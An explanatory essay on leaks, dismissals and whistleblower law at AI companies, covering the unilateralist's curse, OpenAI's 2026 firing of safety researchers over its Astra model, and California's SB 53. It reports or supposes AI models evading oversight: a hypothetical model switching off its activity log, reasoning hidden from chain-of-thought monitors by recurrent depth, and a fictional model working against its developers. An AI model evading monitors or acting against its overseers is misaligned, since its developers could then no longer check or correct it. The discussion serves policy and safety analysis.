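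The company's response can also change the estimate. If a company is half as likely to deny a true story as a false one, its denial lowers the estimate for two independent sources from 80% to 67%. A refusal to comment should barely change the estimate if the company's lawyers tell it to refuse whether or not the story is true. The most useful denials are specific, because later evidence can contradict them. Altman's statement that he hadn't known about the equity provision was specific enough that Vox could check it against his signature four days later.

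## When leaks make AI development less safe

The leak of OpenAI's exit agreements ended a bad practice and apparently hurt nobody outside the company. A leaked model design or unfixed security flaw could hurt many people, even if the leaker is honest and only wants to help. The danger also grows with the number of people who could leak.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose twenty employees know about an unfixed flaw in a model's safeguards. Nineteen think telling a reporter would help attackers more than the public. The twentieth disagrees and emails a reporter, and the other nineteen can't undo the disclosure.

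*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that harmful acts happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can carry them out alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

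In the paper's model, an act such as a leak has a true value V for the common good, which nobody knows. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and leaks if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, a person correctly stays silent as long as her error is no larger than −V, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N people stay silent with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, so

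P(at least one person leaks) = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the leak's true value is one standard deviation below zero. A person leaks only if she overestimates its value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 15.87% of the time.

| People who could leak | Chance that all stay silent | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8413 = 84% | 16% |
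| 5 | 0.8413^5 = 42% | 58% |
| 20 | 0.8413^20 = 3% | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards leaking. The average of the twenty estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the single most favourable one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

An editor who receives the leak might decide not to publish it, which provides a second check. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse applies to the press too. If several newspapers have the story, it will be published as long as one of them thinks publishing is worth the risk.

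### When the errors are shared and leaking is costly

Colleagues who have read the same report and discussed it don't make independent errors. If all twenty made exactly the same error, they would act like one person, and the chance of a leak would stay at 16%. A correlation of 0.5 between any two people's errors weakens the curse but leaves it strong, with a chance of a leak of about 41% for five people and 65% for twenty.

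A leaker may also lose her job and unvested equity, so she might leak only if she thinks the public benefit is more than one standard deviation above zero. In the earlier example, she would then have to overestimate the benefit by more than two standard deviations, which happens only 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one person leaks falls to 11% in a group of five and 37% in a group of twenty.

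Some reluctance to leak is useful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be if proposals are as likely to be good as bad and each person's error is typically as large as the differences between proposals. Each person should act only when her estimate of a proposal's value is above 0.54 standard deviations if two people could act, or above 1 if four could. Fear for her job could therefore make an employee about as cautious as she should be.

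The personal consequences of leaking could also make an employee far too cautious. Suppose a leak would do good, with a true value one standard deviation of estimation error above zero, but the consequences are so severe that nobody leaks unless their estimate is above three. Each person who knows the information then has only a 2.3% chance of leaking it. If five people know and judge independently, it stays secret 89% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so a very high threshold is plausible. But nobody has measured these consequences and errors at an AI company, and we can't use the model to determine whether such companies have too many leaks or too few.

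To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone. They summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". One way to follow it is to leak only if you think most of the people able to leak would vote to do so. You can still believe the majority is wrong, as long as you respect its decision.

The paper's own counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so an imaginary vote among those officials would have required Ellsberg to keep quiet. The paper suggests that the vote could include outsiders. Including them makes a large difference at an AI company, where everyone with access to a test result may own shares, unlike the people the model could harm.

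Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm in the past, a concession that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against them. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. The curse could also exist in a society where people are generally too afraid to act alone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that existing institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such protection is missing. He considers future AI an example of all three. By the same reasoning, an employee who is unsure about a test result takes a smaller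 risk by sending it to a regulator who can check it than by posting it online.

### Dangerous details and faster rivals

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can come from details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or from a general idea alone, because people who learn of it know what to try.

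Suppose a tester at an AI company leaks that a model switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs. That fact alone gives attackers almost nothing they can use. If she attaches the full transcripts to prove it, she may also publish a working method for evading the monitor, and other companies may use the same monitor. Leaving the method out makes the leak safer but harder to verify.

It is unclear from the historical evidence how much harm such details do. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked. Then staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They argued that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether they were right. The draft about Anthropic's Mythos that became public in March 2026 described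 a model with dangerous hacking skills, but such a description doesn't enable anyone else to hack.

A leak can also speed up a competitor. A research team that hears a rival has succeeded with a certain method can stop working on the alternatives. News about a rival's plans may have the same effect. In the earlier example of two companies, each did best to wait only if it expected the other to wait. If someone leaks that one company is preparing a release, the other may rush out its own model, even if the first later decides to wait.

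The physicist Joseph Rotblat's experience shows how fear of a rival can start a race. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

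The claim that leaks speed up rival AI companies is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. These companies also learn from each other's published papers and products, and by hiring each other's researchers. A leak does harm only to the extent that competitors learn something from it that they wouldn't soon have learned anyway. They could learn a great deal from a leaked design for a new model, but close to nothing from a memo about a rushed test.

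### Fewer records and fewer readers

A manager who has read in the newspaper about the two OpenAI employees' emails on poor monitoring may ask the next employee who emails him a similar concern to call instead. He can more easily soften a spoken concern when he passes it on, and nobody will be able to prove later what the employee said.

There is some evidence that people write less when they expect outsiders to read what they write. In 2023, federal judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in a lawsuit brought by the game developer Epic. The chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and some employees had asked colleagues to keep the history off before they discussed a sensitive subject. They were worried about lawyers, but a fear of leaks could easily have the same effect. Ilya Sutskever, who did fear a leak, sent his 2023 memo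 about Sam Altman as a disappearing email.

Executives can also respond to leaks by telling fewer people, which reduces N in the unilateralist's curse. In the first example, cutting the number of people who know from twenty to five lowers the chance of a harmful leak from 97% to 58%, even if their judgment and loyalty stay the same.

When a company responds to leaks by restricting access to safety reports, the people who lose access may be the ones who would have noticed a mistake. Suppose twelve employees read a safety report, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it and a 20% chance of spotting a serious error. If the company limits the report to three of them, the chance of a leak drops from 11% to 3%, but the chance that someone spots the error drops from 93% to 49%. This is a bad trade if the error could lead to a catastrophe and the leak would only be embarrassing.

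AI companies do restrict information in this way, though not only because of leaks. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited sensitive projects to small groups. Staff working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company was reportedly worried mainly about theft by foreign competitors, so the case doesn't show that leaks to the press lead companies to restrict information.

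Sutskever's memo is a better example of the harm, because he kept it so secret that hardly anyone could correct it before the directors acted.

### Broken negotiations

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a plan needs every member of a group to cooperate, because any one of them can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld promised to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but he stayed dead because one giantess refused.

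Suppose five companies secretly negotiate a limit on a risky kind of model, and one person at each could wreck the talks by leaking a draft. The agreement would do good, with a value one standard deviation above zero. Each person still has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrecks the talks, the same as for the harmful leak.

A draft is also easier to attack than a finished agreement. A company may have offered a concession on the condition that the others offer one too. If newspapers report only that company's concession, its investors will ask why it is giving something away. It is hard to establish whether this has happened in AI, although Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, say a leak undermined their own work on limits of this kind.

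Once companies or countries have signed an agreement to limit AI development, insiders can help verify that it is being followed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI research. Inspectors can count computer chips, but a forbidden experiment may leave few visible traces, so the proposal relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could itself leak sensitive information. Scientists can protect the agreement by telling inspectors about a secret project, but publishing the project's methods may help others break it.

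### A fictional leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, contains a leak that comes very late. It is not proof of how a real leak would turn out, but it illustrates the problem of timing.

In the story, safety researchers at a company called OpenBrain find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against its developers. The company already uses the model for its own research. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to The New York Times, and most of the public learns that Agent-4 exists. Amid the outrage, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

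The committee must quickly decide whether to restrict Agent-4. The evidence against the model is serious but inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings. Humans keep control if the company slows down, but the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone if it carries on.

The leak brings oversight that might otherwise never have come. But the officials on the committee have to make an enormous decision about a system they have barely had time to understand, while voters and foreign governments demand action. If they had received the same information six months earlier, they could have commissioned more tests and started talking to China before the gap became so narrow. They would still have lost those months if the leaker had stayed silent in October. In this story, the months of secrecy before the leak do at least as much damage as the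 leak itself.

### Rahul Sagar's case for leaks as a last check

The case for leaking is strongest when an organisation's overseers depend on it for information. Sagar (2013) makes this argument about American national security in *Secrets and Leaks*. Congress and the courts are supposed to stop the president from using secrecy to hide wrongdoing, but they rely mostly on what the executive branch tells them and struggle to judge its claims about the harm disclosure would do, so they tend to defer to it.

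Leaks can break this dependence. Jason Manosevitz, who reviewed the book in 2014 for the CIA's journal, agrees with Sagar that Congress investigates well once it learns from a leak where to look. It can't easily investigate a programme it has never heard of.

In *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"*, a 2013 post about one page of his book, Sagar also gave three reasons to doubt that an independent court or panel could settle disputes over secrecy. The panel would lack the political knowledge to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. It would have to weigh benefits and drawbacks that nobody can measure objectively. Political interests would also try to capture it, and the public could hardly detect this if the panel met in secret.

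He would keep leaks of classified information illegal, but thinks a leaker can be morally justified in breaking the law under five conditions, which Aftergood (2014) quotes in a review for Lawfare. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also come forward publicly, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

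Sagar calls reliance on leaks "bitter medicine" because the public can't be sure which leaks to trust and may end up watching "a battle of leaks and counterleaks". Something like this happened when anonymous sources gave conflicting accounts of OpenAI's Q* project.

The press critic Jack Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), thought that Sagar overestimated the damage leaks do and made his conditions too restrictive. Aftergood thought Sagar gave up too early on reform from within. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch completely overturned agencies' decisions to keep material classified in 27% of the cases it reviewed, and partly overturned them in another 41%.

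The conditions are also hard to apply. Aftergood judged that Edward Snowden, who in 2013 exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, appeared to meet most or all of them. But Sagar himself concluded in *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015) that Snowden's actions were unjustified, because he had treated privacy and transparency as if they outweighed everything else.

Much of Sagar's argument applies to AI companies. California's regulators rely on the companies' own summaries of internal risks, much as OpenAI's old board relied on Altman, and the regulators can't ask about models they don't know exist.

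Manosevitz argues that the most important problem with leakers is that they are neither elected nor appointed by anyone who was, so they may not act in the public interest. This common objection is also weaker for AI leaks, because the same is true of the executives who approve an AI release.

However, AI companies don't exercise public authority, so Sagar's first condition doesn't fit them exactly. The nearest equivalents are breaking the law, violating a published safety framework, or deceiving a regulator. The tester who wants to delay a release may have found none of these. If her company followed its rules and the chief executive made a decision she thinks is dreadful, her leak would reveal a disagreement rather than an abuse. Her case would be much stronger if the company had told regulators that the log always worked.

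AI companies can also let independent evaluators examine their models. OpenAI has promised access to outside evaluators, and if they can see unreleased models and report what they find, the public will depend less on leaks. But Sagar's worry about capture applies to these evaluators too, especially if the company chooses them, pays them, or decides what they may publish.

### Conditions that separate corrective leaks from damaging ones

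Sagar's conditions and the five harms suggest questions that an employee could ask before leaking, or a reader could ask afterwards, but the answers can conflict. Full documents are easier to check than a summary, but also more likely to contain dangerous details. A leaker with only nine days before a release has good reason to hurry, but little time to find out whether her colleagues think she is making a mistake.

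Urgency also isn't always a reason to go to the press, because an official channel designed for emergencies can be fast. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a system that American agencies set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. Within a year, it had cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

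The last row of the table probably matters most. If nobody who reads the leak can stop or fix anything, its main users may be competitors and attackers.

| Condition | More likely to correct a mistake | More likely to do damage |
|---|---|---|
| Technical content | Shows that a problem exists without explaining how to exploit or copy anything | Includes attack methods, unfixed flaws or valuable model designs |
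| Internal and legal channels | The leaker tried them, or has specific evidence that they would fail | She skipped someone who could have stopped the decision |
| Checkability | Outsiders can examine documents or repeat a test | Readers must trust a secondhand account |
| Breadth of disclosure | Contains only what is needed to show the problem | Exposes unrelated files, private messages or negotiations |
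| Urgency | Serious harm is likely before a slower channel could respond | There is still time for a regulator or board to investigate |
| Ability to act | A board, regulator, court or customer can use the information to prevent harm | Only rivals or attackers can make much use of it |

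## Leak investigations, dismissals and fear of speaking

When a company's secrets appear in the press, the employees who talk most to outsiders are obvious suspects, and at an AI company many of them work on safety. In autumn 2026, OpenAI investigated a leak about its Astra model and dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers say was a pretext.

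### A dispute about hidden reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a position paper arguing that companies should preserve this way of checking models. Wang and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the co-authors, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out.

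The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki.

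By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt.

METR was preparing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, which gave Korbak an official reason to talk to him. The two talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

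On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) explains how it works. An ordinary reasoning model writes down each step and reads it back before taking the next one. With recurrent depth, some of the model's layers process their own output several times before the model writes any text. The model does part of its reasoning in these extra passes, which leave no text for a monitor to read.

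Studies suggest that the technique can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, so the detail that alarmed safety researchers was also valuable to competitors.

Pachocki called the article "confused", and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Others worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, but argues that the model's monitorability has fallen further than greater capability alone can explain. Korbak had been working on the cause.

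### From the leak inquiry to the dismissals

Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the first three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal conversations with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

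The Journal broke the news on 1 October. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had told employees that the three shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers".

On 8 October, the researchers published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They denied being The Information's source and asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the researchers that the industry needed a shared commitment to monitorability.

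OpenAI told NPR in a statement that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

| | Researcher's account | OpenAI's account | What outsiders can't check |
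|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | OpenAI said he talked too much to outside safety groups. He had permission and removed secrets | He broke clear policies on sensitive information. Signal was not an approved app, though its use was not the only reason | What the permission covered and what the vanished messages contained |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | The same general charge | What he told METR and which rule that broke |
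| Wang | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. She had asked IT to remove her access to the inbox | The same general charge. The company had no problem with the access itself | How many emails she opened and what she did with them |

The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, because they could have contained secrets or cleared the researchers. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and nobody has publicly identified the source. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being that source.

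The charge against Wang is the hardest to understand. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes an early company statement that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. Later in October, a spokeswoman said Wang's access was not itself the problem. Perhaps OpenAI objects to what she did with an email, but it hasn't said so. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour that one of them shared a board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised the rumour with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption.

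### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and his former teammate Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear at the time what they had supposedly leaked.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached human-level AI, and had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at the company and that he had removed a sensitive detail first. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

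He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies, and had received a formal warning for it. He said the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation".

Office politics is another possible explanation for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever and apparently didn't sign the staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

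Aschenbrenner could name the document and the line at issue, which makes his account easier to test than those of the researchers dismissed in 2026. The disputes are otherwise similar. In both, safety staff say they took secrets out of their material, consulted outsiders as their colleagues did, and then learned that the company considered this a violation. If they are right, OpenAI went two and a half years without making the rule clear, whereas OpenAI's position implies that safety staff kept breaking a rule they should have understood.

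### Why the same dismissal fits two explanations

Safety staff who work with outsiders are the employees most likely to criticise the company, because they see the risks. They are also the most likely to break a vague confidentiality rule, because it might apply to more of their conversations.

Suppose a company has 50 such people and 1,000 other employees. In a year, 20% of the 50 and 2% of the others break the rule. The company dismisses everyone who breaks it, regardless of their opinions.

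| | Employees | Critics | Rule-breakers | Critics among the rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who work with outsiders | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 1,050 | 80 | 30 | 7 |

The company dismisses 7 of its 80 critics (8.8%) but only 23 of the other 970 employees (2.4%). It looks nearly four times as harsh on critics, even though it never considered their views. If it searches only the phones of the 50 safety staff, perhaps because it suspects an outside safety researcher, 60% of the people it dismisses will be critics.

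A company that wanted to get rid of its critics could use the same rule by dismissing the seven critics who broke it and only warning the other 23 violators. Proof that the seven broke the rule therefore doesn't rule out retaliation. Outsiders also need to know what happened to the other 23.

Aschenbrenner alleges this when he says that the leak alone would have earned him a warning. In its statement about the three researchers, OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it presumably decided that these weren't good-faith mistakes. A manager who is tired of an employee's objections may be slower to believe that the employee acted in good faith, perhaps without noticing the bias.

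### Evidence that would separate secrecy from retaliation

A written rule that existed before the conduct would help OpenAI's case, if it was specific enough to follow. OpenAI calls its policies clear but hasn't published the ones that the three supposedly broke. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that the company said its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, but METR is not one. A company can also call an app unapproved without ever having told staff not to use it.

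Anthropic set a clearer limit that October, when it told staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators except in certain categories, including model architectures. This suggests that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to guard Astra's design, since even a company that gave evaluators broad access withheld such designs. It also shows that a company can put the limit in writing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes protocols for evaluators' discussions with employees, came out on 16 November, more than six weeks after the dismissals.

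The most informative thing to check is whether OpenAI treated employees equally. It questioned other employees during the inquiry. Without naming anyone, it could say how many it questioned, how many had used unapproved apps for work, and how many of those kept their jobs.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a dismissal is equally likely to be retaliation or ordinary enforcement of secrecy rules. If 90% of companies punishing critics would refuse to explain the dismissal, and 70% of companies enforcing secrecy would too, a refusal raises the probability of retaliation only to 56%. If the observer then learns that less critical colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs, which would happen in 60% of retaliatory cases and 10% of ordinary ones, the probability rises to about 88%.

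OpenAI could also state its evidence. Companies have ordinary reasons not to do this in public, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but these are weaker reasons not to tell the dismissed employees. Korbak said he received nothing in writing, and Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly. A private letter would at least let them answer a specific charge.

Someone who doesn't report to the executives responsible for the dismissals could examine the phone records, the policies and the treatment of other staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received the researchers' letter, but no independent review has become public. Outsiders may see only a summary of such a review, as happened after Altman's dismissal in 2023.

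In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His claims are unproven, but a lawsuit like his can force a company to produce emails and its managers to testify under oath.

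California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the attack on Hugging Face, but it might also reveal relevant documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found.

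### How unclear rules silence people nobody has threatened

Suppose there are ten kinds of contact with an outside evaluator, ranked from harmless to reckless, and the company forbids only the last three. Employees who know this can use the first seven. An employee who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs might think the ban could start anywhere from the fourth kind to the eighth. If she can't risk being wrong, she will stop at the third, and the evaluator will lose four kinds of contact that the company allows.

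The tester who saw a model switch off its log in 4 of 50 runs might be in this position. If an evaluator asks her on a call whether anything odd has happened lately, she may say no. The evaluator won't know she withheld anything, and her managers may believe that everyone still speaks freely.

Balesni says that he had authorisation, checked with his managers and still lost his job. Colleagues who believe him may no longer trust that getting a manager's approval first will protect them, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him that it can't disclose.

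Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, said in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements had historically threatened staff with losing vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had given up its power to cancel vested equity by then, but Hilton wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

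### How strong the evidence of fear is

The direct evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI comes mostly from the people it dismissed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "you could be next".

Korbak and Wang are both well placed to hear from frightened colleagues, but colleagues who think the dismissals were fair have less reason to call them. The two also want to show that OpenAI treated them badly. OpenAI replies that lively safety debates happen there every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations, but it has given no figures either.

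Some of the fear predates the dismissals. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's treatment of a small nonprofit and wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune's *A 3 person policy non profit that worked on California's AI* (2025). Nearly a quarter of the people on an early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names that July. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a critic of ChatGPT's adult mode on disputed grounds. The October dismissals may therefore explain only part of any fear staff feel now.

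Some employees kept talking and were among Axios's anonymous sources on unreleased models that November. An employee may find it safer to speak anonymously to a reporter than to sign an objection that her managers will read, so leaks could increase while internal dissent declines.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes another possible chilling effect, this time on OpenAI's new evaluation programme. All three former researchers consider the programme's terms a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. The programme also depends partly on conversations with staff. If employees fear they could lose their jobs for answering frankly, evaluators will learn less than the formal terms suggest.

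Research on other workplaces gives some idea of how common retaliation is, but the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisals. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies and found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower claimed they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

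The second figure is higher partly because the study looked only at major scandals with named whistleblowers. Most people who report a problem never become part of a scandal, and many of them have an easier time. Both figures also rely on employees' own accounts. An employer might have had another reason for a dismissal or a bad review, so the figures may count some ordinary discipline as retaliation.

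Neither figure measures a chilling effect, which would require counting people who said nothing. OpenAI could estimate the effect better by comparing how many safety concerns its staff raised, and how often they contacted evaluators, before and after October 2026. But a drop in concerns could also mean that the models had improved, so the company would also need an outsider to run an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had recently decided not to report something and why.

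## Legal protection for reporting outside the company

Legal protection would give employees who fear dismissal more reason to speak up. But most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and an AI company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. The Right to Warn letter made this complaint in 2024.

American whistleblower protections are a patchwork, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The federal law that protects general warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees. Private-sector protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

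Suppose the tester's company has a safety framework that requires a reliable activity log before any model goes on sale. Her model switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs, but the chief executive decides that a second monitor is good enough and keeps the release date. No statute sets a standard for activity logs, so he may have broken only the company's own policy. If she reports this outside the company, her legal protection depends on whether a law covers her, whether it covers this kind of concern, whom she tells, and what a court can do if the company punishes her.

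### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester almost certainly qualifies, but contractors don't, nor does an engineer on the payments team who finds the same result by chance. Legislators removed contractors from an earlier draft while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

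The tester could rely on either of two grounds. One is reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that disables its own log might be starting to evade control, but four missing logs are weak evidence of a risk on that scale. It is hard to predict whether a court would find her belief reasonable.

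The other ground is that the company has violated the state's new rules for AI developers. This ground is more useful to her because a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a large company that violates its own framework also breaks state law. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above the 50-casualty threshold. That is true of the first ground, but they overlook the second.

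Her protection could then depend on how the company worded its framework, because hedged promises narrow what staff can safely report. If the framework requires a reliable log before release, she can report a violation. But if it lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk, he may have complied by doing so, and she would again have to argue that the release risks a catastrophe.

Where the four runs took place also matters. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count as a "critical safety incident" if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. If the model switched off its log during ordinary coding work, the company might have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the company failed to do so, she could report that as a violation.

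SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper or to METR. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects any employee who reports a legal violation to a government agency. An employee whom SB 53 doesn't cover, such as a payments engineer, could therefore still report that the company had violated its safety framework. The narrow definition of a covered employee mainly hurts people who see a danger but can't point to a violation.

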